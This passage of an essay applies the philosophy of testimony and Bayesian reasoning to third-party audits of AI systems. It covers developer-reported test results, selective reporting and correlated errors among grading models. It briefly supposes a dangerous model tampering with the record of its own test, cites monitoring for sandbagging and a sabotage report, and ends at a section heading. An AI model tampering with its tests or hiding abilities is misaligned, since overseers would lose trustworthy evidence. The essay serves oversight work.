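Hardwig explains why people who divide up an inquiry must rely on one another. Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), explains why a community should want to divide its work among rival methods. In his example, chemists trying to discover a molecule's structure can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising. If every chemist therefore chooses the photographs, and only model-building would have worked, the community fails even though each member chose sensibly.

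In the simpler version of his model, Kitcher supposes that each extra worker improves a method's chance of success, but by less and less. With n people at work the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the method responds to more workers. If N people are available and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

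n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.2. The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 chemists should study photographs and 8 should build models. Their joint chance of success is then 78.5%, compared with 58.9% if all 20 study photographs.

Kitcher also found that chemists competing selfishly for a prize may divide themselves among methods in nearly the best way, because a chemist who picks a neglected method shares the prize with fewer rivals. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon doubt this and, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that slightly weaker assumptions lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

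Kitcher's argument is a reason for auditors to use different methods instead of all relying on the same benchmark. But it gives no reason to believe what any of them reports. It also assumes that the chemists will recognise a correct answer once somebody has it, which is seldom true of audits. If one auditor finds a chatbot safe and another, using a different method, finds it dangerous, the regulator still has to decide whom to believe.

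### Does a speaker deserve belief by default?

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs a reason to believe a speaker. David Hume thought that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown us that people's reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces testimony to ordinary evidence. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) defends a more modest form, in which a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, but does not have to show that testimony in general is reliable.

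The best argument for reductionism is that a hearer can usually find grounds for trusting a speaker, and that if he didn't have to look for them, he would believe any confident liar. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), shows how much these grounds can matter. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. It seems reasonable to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

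The main difficulty for reductionism is that nobody seems to have observed enough. To learn from experience that engineers' reports are reliable, you would have to compare many of them with the facts, and you would get most of those facts from other people. Goldman tentatively suggests that this problem may be overstated. Small children mostly hear people talk about things that they and the speaker can both see, such as a cat in the room, so they may gather good evidence early on that speakers know what they are talking about.

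Anti-reductionists hold that testimony deserves belief unless there is reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid took this view in the eighteenth century and C. A. J. Coady in the twentieth. Their best argument is that we would otherwise know almost nothing, since children have to believe adults before they have the words or evidence to check what they are told. In Tyler Burge's version, quoted by Goldman, a person may accept any intelligible statement "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". But this view appears to permit blind trust in strangers, and it doesn't help a hearer choose between two speakers who contradict each other.

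The dispute is sharpest when the hearer knows nothing in particular about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the null setting and gives the example of asking a stranger for directions, though even then the hearer soon notices whether the stranger is local. An auditor is far from the null setting because it knows who the developer is and what the developer stands to gain. It has Burge's stronger reasons for doubt before the audit begins, so an anti-reductionist should want further grounds for belief, just as Fricker would.

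Reductionists and anti-reductionists would disagree more about whether to trust an answer key written years ago by a chemist with no stake in the audit. An anti-reductionist would accept the key unless there was a reason to doubt it, while a reductionist would first ask who the chemist was and how often such keys contain mistakes. When an audit depends heavily on the key, the reductionist's approach seems more sensible, because asking takes little effort and a wrong key could reverse the result.

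### What an auditor can learn about its sources

Goldman was mainly interested in novices who must choose between two experts. He compared them with a juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. He proposed five kinds of evidence about experts: how well they answer each other's arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to judge their expertise rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. An AI auditor has some of this evidence. Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), accepts that people use such evidence but doubts that it can help novices choose between experts in the way Goldman wants.

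An auditor seldom hears a real argument between experts, because the developer employs most of the people who know enough to contradict it, though METR did see a critique of Anthropic's sabotage report by the company's stress-testing team. Levy objects that a novice can't tell a good rebuttal from a smooth one, and that a well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than a genuine expert who lacks the same skill. This is a serious problem for an auditor judging chemistry without a chemist, but less serious for METR when the subject is software. Levy compares novices who try to settle such disputes to experts who make judgments outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. METR avoided this when it declined to look deeply into how AI might automate biology.

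Agreement among experts is easier to observe, but according to Goldman it adds weight only if the experts are independent, because someone who would repeat whatever the first expert said provides no further evidence. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is true in general. One reason to doubt it is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and his choice is then some evidence about the leader. Still, a developer's engineers have often read the same logs and attended the same meetings, so confirmation from ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations. Levy adds that scientists depend on one another so heavily, and in ways that differ so much between fields, that only a specialist can tell sensible deference from herding.

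Expert appraisals are more useful for judging some sources than others. A chemist who wrote test questions has degrees, publications and colleagues whom the auditor can consult. Auditors have much less of this kind of evidence about people who evaluate AI systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that no standards yet exist even for assessors who work inside a company.

An auditor already knows a good deal about the developer's interests, and most of it is reason for caution, because the developer gains from a favourable result. Readers of an audit also have to consider the auditor's interests, since auditors may depend on developers for contracts or, like METR, for access.

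Track records are more promising, because an auditor can create one by repeating some of the developer's tests and seeing whether the results match. Goldman reports that Kitcher, in later work, called this sort of comparison calibration. A scientist calibrates a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject. But a good record in one area may not carry over to another. A developer that always reports benchmark scores correctly may still be wrong about what its training taught a model to conceal. Auditors can rarely check claims about concealment, so the developer's record will mostly cover claims that auditors can check for themselves and have less need to take on trust.

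Levy concludes that these criteria only let us extend trust we already have to new people and claims, so they are of little use to a novice with no idea whom to trust. An auditor is better placed than Levy's novice to the extent that it can test some claims for itself, because its trust then starts from its own tests rather than another person's word.

### Vigilance, and reliance without trust

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) describes how people weigh what others tell them by judging the speaker and comparing the message with what they already believe. Kubsch's *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) uses this idea to explain how much checking makes sense when people share the work. Trusting everyone means adopting their mistakes, but checking everything means redoing all the work alone, so scrutiny should be proportional to how unreliable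 a claim is likely to be. It does not have to be perfect, because somebody else may catch what you missed.

An auditor can rely less than a scientist can on others to catch its mistakes, because the people who read an audit usually have less access than the auditor had. If the auditor may be the last outsider able to notice an error, it should check more than a scientist would in a similar position.

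Kubsch also warns that AI systems write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, so the cues people normally use to judge a speaker don't work. Auditors face this problem when they hand analysis to AI agents, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), argue that accuracy alone does not justify relying on such output, and that users must also be able to inspect its basis and contest it. A grading model that labels a reply "harmless" gives an auditor nothing to dispute unless it also quotes the passage it considered.

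Machery, in *Science Without Trust* (2025), thinks philosophers have exaggerated the need for trust. He defines trusting a speaker as assuming that she has good reasons for what she says, and relying on her as assuming only that she can speak from good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers, for example, rely on hitters who miss more often than they hit, even when those hitters are their best. A lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions, believing only that they might be right, and ask again when he meets someone else.

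The distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them has practical consequences in science. Machery cites a senior researcher who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later learned that the colleague had been inventing them. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* mentions several such cases, collected by Hanne Andersen, in which senior scientists "trusted" the wrong person. Someone who merely relied on the colleague would have had no reason to stop looking at the data.

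METR acted like the hiker when it interviewed an Anthropic employee after reading the company's written answers. But reliance in Machery's sense still assumes that the speaker is trying to get things right, and when the speaker is a developer with a stake in the result, whether it is trying to do so is part of what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who relies on a developer's assurances also should not write "The model has no suppressed abilities", because reliance cannot support so strong a claim. METR avoided overstating its evidence when it presented OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as unverified.

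### Does an audit merely repeat the developer's word?

People ask for audits because they are unwilling to take the developer's word. If the auditor takes the developer's word too, the audit seems to gain them nothing. They may even be worse off, because they now believe two parties support a claim that only one has investigated. Hardwig's analysis supports this objection, since it holds that one person's reliance on another adds nothing to the case for a claim.

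Defenders of audits can reply that an auditor does more than pass on statements. It chooses the questions, cross-examines the people who answer them, draws its own inferences and takes responsibility for the result. The strength of this reply depends on which of these things the auditor managed to do.

It matters who chooses the subjects, because a developer left to itself decides what to mention. With its checklist, METR chose what to ask Anthropic about, including subjects on which an honest answer might have been embarrassing. But an auditor can ask only about what it thinks of, and a developer can't report observations that nobody made.

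Cross-examination works best when it asks for detail. A false account becomes harder to keep consistent as it grows, and an honest person who answered too quickly may go back and look, as Anthropic did on the question of training pressure. However, Hardwig points out that a layperson may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's competence can judge whether it is devastating. An auditor may have that competence and still lack the evidence to check an answer. When Anthropic explained in private why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models, METR could judge whether the explanation made sense, but would have needed its own evidence to establish that the explanation was true.

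The auditor's inferences are its most secure contribution, because readers can often check them without any access. The questionnaire for the staff survey came from Anthropic, but METR pointed out how little the answers could establish. Such an inference is more trustworthy when it goes against the developer. A company has little motive to invent weaknesses in its own evidence, so an auditor can safely use that evidence to show that an argument fails. To show that the model is safe, the auditor also needs the favourable statements to be true, because sound reasoning from a false statement gives no assurance.

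Responsibility is harder to assess. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, quotes Jean Goodwin's description of the appeal to expert authority as "a blackmail and bond transaction", which gives citizens some reason to trust what the expert says. An auditor that signs a conclusion similarly puts up its reputation as a bond, so it has a reason to be careful as long as someone could later discover a mistake and trace it to the auditor.

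Responsibility can easily become diffuse in large scientific collaborations. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* describes a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations take up 24 of its 33 pages. In 1991 a team at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, had to set criteria for who could count as an author. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla, in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), argue that research spread over so many people creates a crisis of accountability. They propose a model of the collaboration itself that would describe the participants' interests and values and how these affected their methods and results.

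An audit has far fewer participants, but it can still be unclear which of them is responsible for a claim. The developer can tell the public that an outside body reviewed its claims, while the outside body can reply that it said it was relying on the developer's statements. That disclosure is honest and readers need it, but it leaves the developer responsible for the statements, as before the audit. If the statements are confidential, readers also cannot tell afterwards who got them wrong.

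One way to judge whether an audit adds anything on a particular point is to ask whether the auditor's work would probably have revealed a false statement by the developer. METR's examination of the survey passes this test, since it did reveal a false statement. Its acceptance of Anthropic's private answer about the unscanned training environments fails, because METR describes no check of its own that would have exposed a mistake, so its review only repeats Anthropic's word. An audit is most misleading when readers trust it because of the claims it tested, but its general conclusion depends on claims it only repeated.

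### Honest answers to a different question

The objection about repeating the developer's word concerns a source with an interest in the result, but auditors also rely on disinterested people who have often never seen the system. Downes, in *Trust and its significance in social epistemology*, summarises a paper that distinguishes two ways a speaker can let us down, by being mistaken ("pollution") or by misleading us ("deception"). A source who never saw the system may be correct and honest but still no help, because what they said was true of something else.

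Suppose a chemist with no stake in any AI company writes a set of questions to test whether students understand how toxic compounds react, and every answer in her key is correct. Years later, an auditor uses the questions to judge whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a poison gas. The chatbot scores badly, perhaps because the questions demand theory that an amateur could do without. The chemist was never asked about amateurs or chatbots, so she is not quite like Goldman's blindfolded man, who claimed to describe cars he could not see. The auditor made the claim about the chatbot and is responsible for the mistake.

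An auditor therefore needs different checks for the two kinds of source. With a developer, it should look for records made before anyone knew what result would be convenient, and for witnesses the company does not control. These checks would not have helped with the chemist, because her honesty was never in doubt. In her case, the auditor has to find out what question she was answering, for whom and when, and whether an answer to that question settles the one in the audit. It usually needs a second chemist to do this.

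An auditor can also predict the direction of a developer's error more easily than that of the chemist's. A developer that wants to release a model will tend to err towards calling it safe, so if it reports that the model helped with part of a dangerous task, the auditor can assume the model can help at least that much. The chemist's questions might make the chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is, and knowing that she is unbiased doesn't help the auditor tell which.

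Many sources are reliable in some respects but not in others. A benchmark's author may want it to look difficult, and a human grader may care more about finishing the batch than about the result. Developers can also give true answers to a slightly different question from the one they were asked, as Anthropic did when METR asked about whistleblowing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead, and interviews about its good faith would not have exposed the difference, but METR could find it by comparing the reply with the question.

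## How much should an unchecked report change an auditor's conclusion?

An auditor that decides to rely on a report still has to decide how much weight to give it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The auditor multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

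Suppose a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one passes with probability 0.2. A safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. An auditor that started with even odds that the model was safe, and then watched it pass, should put the probability that it is safe at 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. But auditors often have only the developer's statement that the model passed, and the developer might have said so even if the model had failed.

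### From the test to the report of the test

Courts have the same problem with witnesses. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) describes a witness who says the defendant was at the scene of a crime. The jury has to infer from the testimony that the defendant was there, and then from his presence that he committed the crime. Schum and Martin call this a cascaded inference. They warn against confusing the testimony with the event, because a witness who isn't perfectly credible might say the same thing whether or not the event occurred.

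To apply this to the test, let H be the claim that the model is safe and E the event that it passed. The reporter announces a pass with probability h if the model passed, and with probability f if it did not. A safe model can lead to an announced pass in two ways. It may pass and the reporter may say so, which has probability h × P(E|H), or it may fail and the reporter may announce a pass anyway, which has probability f × (1 − P(E|H)). These add up to f + (h − f)P(E|H). The same reasoning applies to a dangerous model, so the likelihood ratio of the report is

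[f + (h − f)P(E|H)] / [f + (h − f)P(E|not H)]

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. An auditor who starts at even odds and sees a pass firsthand should become 82% confident that the model is safe. Now suppose the auditor has only a report, and that 98% of passes and 20% of failures are reported as passes, with the false passes due to anything from scoring errors to lies. The probability of a reported pass is then 0.902 for a safe model and 0.356 for a dangerous one, a ratio of about 2.5, so the auditor should move to 72% instead of 82%.

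If h is larger than f and neither depends on whether the model is safe, the ratio cannot exceed h/f. The numerator is at most h, because P(E|H) is at most 1, and the denominator is at least f. In the example the limit is 4.9, so even if every safe model passed the test and every dangerous one failed, the developer's report could raise the auditor's probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 83%. Past a certain point, a better test helps the auditor little unless the reporting also improves.

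The weight of a report also depends on how common the reported event is. Suppose the test were much harder, so that a safe model passes with probability 0.09 and a dangerous one with probability 0.02. A witnessed pass still has a ratio of 4.5, but a reported pass has a ratio of only 1.25, because even for safe models, false reports of a pass would outnumber true ones. Schum and Martin conclude more generally that the rarer the reported event, the more credible its source may need to be.

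### False passes matter more than missed ones

Reporters can err by announcing a pass that did not happen or by failing to announce one that did. When an auditor hears of a pass, the possibility of the first error weakens the report as evidence much more than the possibility of the second.

| Reporter | h | f | Ratio of a reported pass | Probability of safety, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
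| Perfect, as if the auditor had watched | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 79% |
| The reporter in the example | 0.98 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Overlooks many passes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 68% |
| Eager to announce a pass | 0.98 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Very reluctant to announce a pass | 0.3 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 80% |

The reluctant reporter misses most passes, but its report of a pass is stronger evidence than the careful reporter's, because it almost never reports a pass that did not happen. Schum and Martin found the same pattern in testimony. When a witness who observes poorly gives testimony they are strongly biased against giving, it can be as valuable as the same testimony from a witness who observes well but is biased towards giving it.

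This supports the earlier point that an auditor can safely use a developer's admissions. Suppose the reporter in the example always announces either a pass or a failure. A witnessed failure multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and a reported failure multiplies them by 6.6. A reported failure is therefore nearly as strong evidence as a witnessed one, although a reported pass is much weaker evidence than a witnessed pass.

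So far h and f have been the same for safe and dangerous models, but they may differ. A dangerous model might tamper with the record of its own test, or a developer with a very bad result might have more reason to hide it. If f is 0.1 when the model is safe and 0.5 when it is dangerous, the ratio for a reported pass drops to 1.5. If f rises above about 0.87 for a dangerous model, a reported pass becomes evidence of danger, even though passing the test is evidence of safety. Schum and Martin show that, in general, testimony can support an event, and the event can support a conclusion, without the testimony supporting the conclusion.

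An auditor should still give some weight to what a developer tells it. In the example, an auditor that ignored the reported pass would stay at 50% when it should move to 72%. Haynes studied how financial auditors weigh what a client's managers say, and found that this evidence moved auditors less than other people. The auditors in her study were also more sensitive to doubts about the source than to doubts about the evidence, which is contrary to the theory of cascaded inference. Under some conditions, they may have failed to see that the managers' information was valuable.

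### Five runs and one announcement

A developer can mislead an auditor without saying anything false. Suppose it runs five variants of the test, with different prompts and settings, and reports only a run that the model passed. If the runs are independent, a safe model passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.1⁵, which is almost 1. A dangerous model does so with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The developer is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be able to report a pass if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

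| Runs made, with one pass reported | Ratio | Probability of safety, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 53% |

The full results would have been far more informative. If the model passed all five runs, the ratio would be about 1,800 in favour of safety. If it passed one and failed four, the ratio would be about 900 in favour of danger. The statement "The model passed this run" is true in both cases. However carefully an auditor repeats the run it received, it can't learn from that how many runs the developer made.

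A developer can select favorable results without meaning to hide anything. If it accepts a pass immediately but reruns the test after a failure because it suspects faulty equipment, it has effectively run the test twice and kept the better result. That lowers the ratio from 4.5 to 2.75. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey could bias a result in the same direction, but these figures do not apply there because the follow-up conversations were not independent repetitions of the survey.

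Assuming the runs are independent makes the loss look as large as it can be. If the five variants are so alike that the model passes all or none of them, the developer gains nothing by choosing among them, and the ratio stays at 4.5. An auditor should worry most about selection when the developer could have run the test in many ways and each could plausibly have given a different answer.

### When silence is bad news

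An auditor that suspects a developer of reporting only selected results can ask for the rest. If the developer refuses, a well-known argument in economics implies that the auditor should assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

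Suppose models have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and each developer knows its own model's score. If auditors treat a silent developer as average, they give it a 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 do better by publishing their scores. The silent developers then average 2, so those with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 gain nothing by publishing, so auditors who understand this treat silence as a score of 1.

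Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst he was shown. This is a sensible rule for an auditor that has time to read only ten of a developer's hundred test reports and lets the developer choose them.

The argument depends on conditions that audits often don't meet. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom leaves open the case in which nobody can check how many facts the salesman has. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, adds that silence need not mean the worst news if disclosure has drawbacks or if the silent party may have nothing to disclose. Developers can often claim both excuses, because publishing a test of dangerous abilities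 may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and the developer may never have run the test.

A developer that withholds bad news can look the same as one that has no news. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's product test is sometimes inconclusive. Sellers disclose good results and withhold bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or an inconclusive one.

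How much an auditor should infer from a developer's silence depends on the probability, t, that the developer has a conclusive result. Suppose the developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. A developer with a dangerous model is then always silent, and one with a safe model is silent with probability 1 − t, so the likelihood ratio of silence, safe to dangerous, is 1 − t. An auditor who starts with a 50% probability that the model is safe should lower it to about 5% if t is 0.95, but only to about 41% if t is 0.3.

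An auditor can therefore learn more from silence by first establishing that the developer has looked for the problem, as METR did when it asked Anthropic about its monitoring for sandbagging. Schum and Martin make a related point about witnesses who say "I don't know". If the witness is truthful, the answer has no value as evidence, but if other facts suggest that the witness does know, a jury can learn more from the evasion than from a plain answer.

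Confidentiality makes the argument weaker for everyone except the auditor. Anthropic had ordinary commercial reasons to keep its checklist answers private, so readers should not assume the answers were bad. Silence could even be reassuring if a law severely punished developers for hiding dangerous results and nobody rewarded them for announcing safe ones.

### Do agreeing reports add up?

If one report has a ratio of 2.5 and a colleague of the reporter says the same thing, an auditor shouldn't multiply by 2.5 again, because both people are reporting one test. Multiplying would give a ratio of 6.4, which is higher than the 4.5 the auditor would have if it had watched the test itself.

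The correct calculation uses the probability of both announcements together. Suppose the two reporters each have h of 0.98 and f of 0.2 and make their mistakes independently. If the model passed, the probability that both announce a pass is 0.98², or about 0.96. If it failed, the probability that both wrongly announce a pass is 0.2², or 0.04. The combined ratio is 3.9. A third such reporter would raise it to 4.4, and adding more could never raise it above 4.5. If the second reporter only read the first one's report, the ratio stays at 2.5.

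People tend to miss that a second witness to the same event adds less evidence than the first. Schum and Martin asked 20 subjects to weigh the evidence in a simulated trial. When the subjects judged each item as a whole, they gave the second witness almost exactly as much weight as the first. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities behind the testimony, and the researchers combined these with a formula, the second witness typically received less weight, which corrected the error. The subjects also agreed with one another most when they worked in these smaller steps, though agreement does not prove accuracy.

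Conflicting reports can still favour one conclusion. Schum and Kelly, in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (1973), worked out formulas for several unreliable sources that may confirm or contradict one another. Suppose one of the two reporters announces a pass and the other a failure. Both are much more likely to announce a false pass than a false failure, so the failure deserves more belief. Together, the two reports have a ratio of about 3.9 in favour of danger, so an auditor that treated them as cancelling out would miss strong evidence.

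### How many opinions are there in a panel?

Auditors often need thousands of verdicts on a system's outputs, and they may use several grading models to guard against the faults of any one. A majority vote should be much more accurate than a single grader if the models make different mistakes, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they are wrong on the same items (correlated errors).

Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. Take n graders whose errors are equally variable, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Their average is therefore as steady as that of a smaller number of independent graders, the effective number:

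n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of graders is n when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many graders the auditor adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models labelled pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. This gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

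The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best grader got 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel got 77.7% right and the best grader got 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct answers. An auditor needs some correct answers to find out which grader is best, so it can't simply replace the panel with that grader.

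The effective number describes how steady an average is, so an auditor should not treat nine agreeing models as exactly two independent witnesses. A more direct measure is how often unanimous verdicts are right. In Kohli's data they were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous verdicts from nine independent graders of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Both figures count the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Unanimous models might do better on clearer questions.

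*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation ρ of 0.206 among ten judges, which leaves about 3.5 effective votes, compared with 2.2 for the previous panel. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random training seed did not remove the shared errors. The difference between the two panels suggests that ρ depends on the task and the models, so auditors should measure it on their own material where they can.

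### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the versions disagree. If the versions fail independently, two of them should rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

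Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson, who ran the experiment, told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and checked the answers against those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

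Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 joint failures. The difference was so large that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for their program.

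Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone.

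Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion about N-version programming to this one application. Joint failures were still rare, at about one case in 800. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. A later analysis of the same programs by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. The question has become practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap. If one model writes all the versions, we have even less reason to expect independent mistakes than with 27 students.

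Auditors' errors may therefore be correlated even when their organisations are independent. Two evaluators who have never met may both overlook the same hard case, and are even more likely to if they use the same tools.

### Auditors that share parts with the system they audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, consider an AI agent that checks the work of another AI agent. If one misses a fault with probability p_A and the other with probability p_B, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss it with probability

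p_A p_B + ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)]

Some text copies of the paper omit the square root, but the formula is wrong without it. If two agents each miss the same 10% of faults, they jointly miss 10%. The formula gives 10% with the square root and less than 2% without it. If ρ is 0.44, the value implied by nine judges with two effective votes, two agents that each miss 10% of faults jointly miss 4.9%, compared with 1% if they were independent.

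Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the correlation with a common-cause model from reliability engineering. Two agents may share a model family, training data, software tools or safety filters. With probability γ, a shared part makes both miss the fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. If k auditors have the same shared parts, they all miss the fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding more such auditors lowers this probability toward γ, but not below it.

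Ghanem and Al-Bander's best-known figure is for a company whose internal audit team uses a second agent, from the same model family, to recheck a purchasing agent. They calculated, rather than measured in any company, that the team would report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and the second could in principle see. They assumed that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a common cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. Under these assumptions, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, which gives 5.9%. When they varied the last two assumptions over what they considered a reasonable range, the result ran from 2.0% to 15.7%.

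The model also doesn't settle how much a large panel can help. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a γ of about 4.6% from the published result on nine judges, but they accept a critic's point that this is only an upper limit, because the same correlation could arise without a shared cause if some faults are harder to spot than others. The share of faults that all nine reviewers miss is 4.6% if the correlation comes from a common cause, and about 0.9% if it comes only from differences in difficulty. Both explanations predict the same results for any pair of reviewers, so an auditor can tell them apart only by giving three or more reviewers the same known faults.

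Still, the model gives auditors a reason to check what their tools have in common with the system they are auditing. For example, Apollo used a grader based on OpenAI's o3 to read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Nobody has shown that the two models shared a blind spot, but a second grader from OpenAI would have been a weak check on the first. A person or a simple rule-based program would have less in common with GPT-5, though either could still miss the hard cases.

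### Deciding with guessed numbers

One objection to these calculations is that nobody knows h, f or ρ. A developer doesn't publish the rate at which it announces false passes, so an auditor that picks 0.2 is guessing, and using a number may make the result look more scientific than it is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raise a similar complaint about software on which lives depend. They argue that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to substitute for an experiment.

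An auditor can use a range of values for f, though the objection is right about single values. Suppose the auditor believes only that f lies between 0.05 and 0.4. With h at 0.98, the reported pass raises the auditor's probability from 50% to between 64% and 79%. If the auditor would do the same thing at any probability in that range, it doesn't need to know f more precisely.

The auditor can also start from the decision and work out how large f could be before the report was no longer enough to support it. The values below again assume even starting odds, h of 0.98 and the test from the example.

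| Probability of safety the auditor needs | Ratio this requires | Largest f that still allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 53% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 24% |
| 80% | 4 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | None |

An auditor that needs 70% only has to judge whether this developer would announce a pass after more than about one in four failures. It can often judge this with some confidence from the developer's record and from how easily someone could expose a false announcement. An auditor that needs 80% has to be far surer of the developer's honesty, and should probably repeat some of the tests. Even a pass the auditor witnessed would not raise its confidence to 90%, so an auditor that needs 90% should look for a better test or more evidence of another kind instead of arguing about the developer's honesty.

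The same approach works for ρ. If an auditor wants the equivalent of at least three independent opinions from nine graders, ρ must be no more than 0.25. The correlation was higher than that in Kohli's panel and lower in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The auditor therefore can't tell from published figures whether the graders meet this limit, and has to measure their correlation on a sample with known answers, allowing for errors in those answers.

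Starting from even odds is also an assumption, and readers may disagree about it more than about anything else. An auditor can state the ratio and let readers choose their own starting odds. After a report with a ratio of 2.5, a reader who already thought the model 80% likely to be safe would go to 91%, and one who started at 20% would go to 39%.

Break-even values are least helpful when the stakes are high enough that an auditor needs to be nearly certain. For one report to raise an auditor's confidence from 50% to 99.9%, h/f would have to be at least 999, which means the developer could falsely report a pass for no more than about one in a thousand failures. Hardly any developer has a record long enough to show a rate that low, and checking a few dozen of its reports could not establish it.

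## What happens to an audit when its labels are wrong?

The calculations so far assumed that a model passes a test only if it has done what the test requires. That assumption depends on labels, the categories or reference answers that people attach to items, such as "solved" for a programming task or "harmful" for a chatbot's reply. If the labels are wrong, an auditor can run every test itself and still reach a false conclusion.

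### Mistakes in standard test sets

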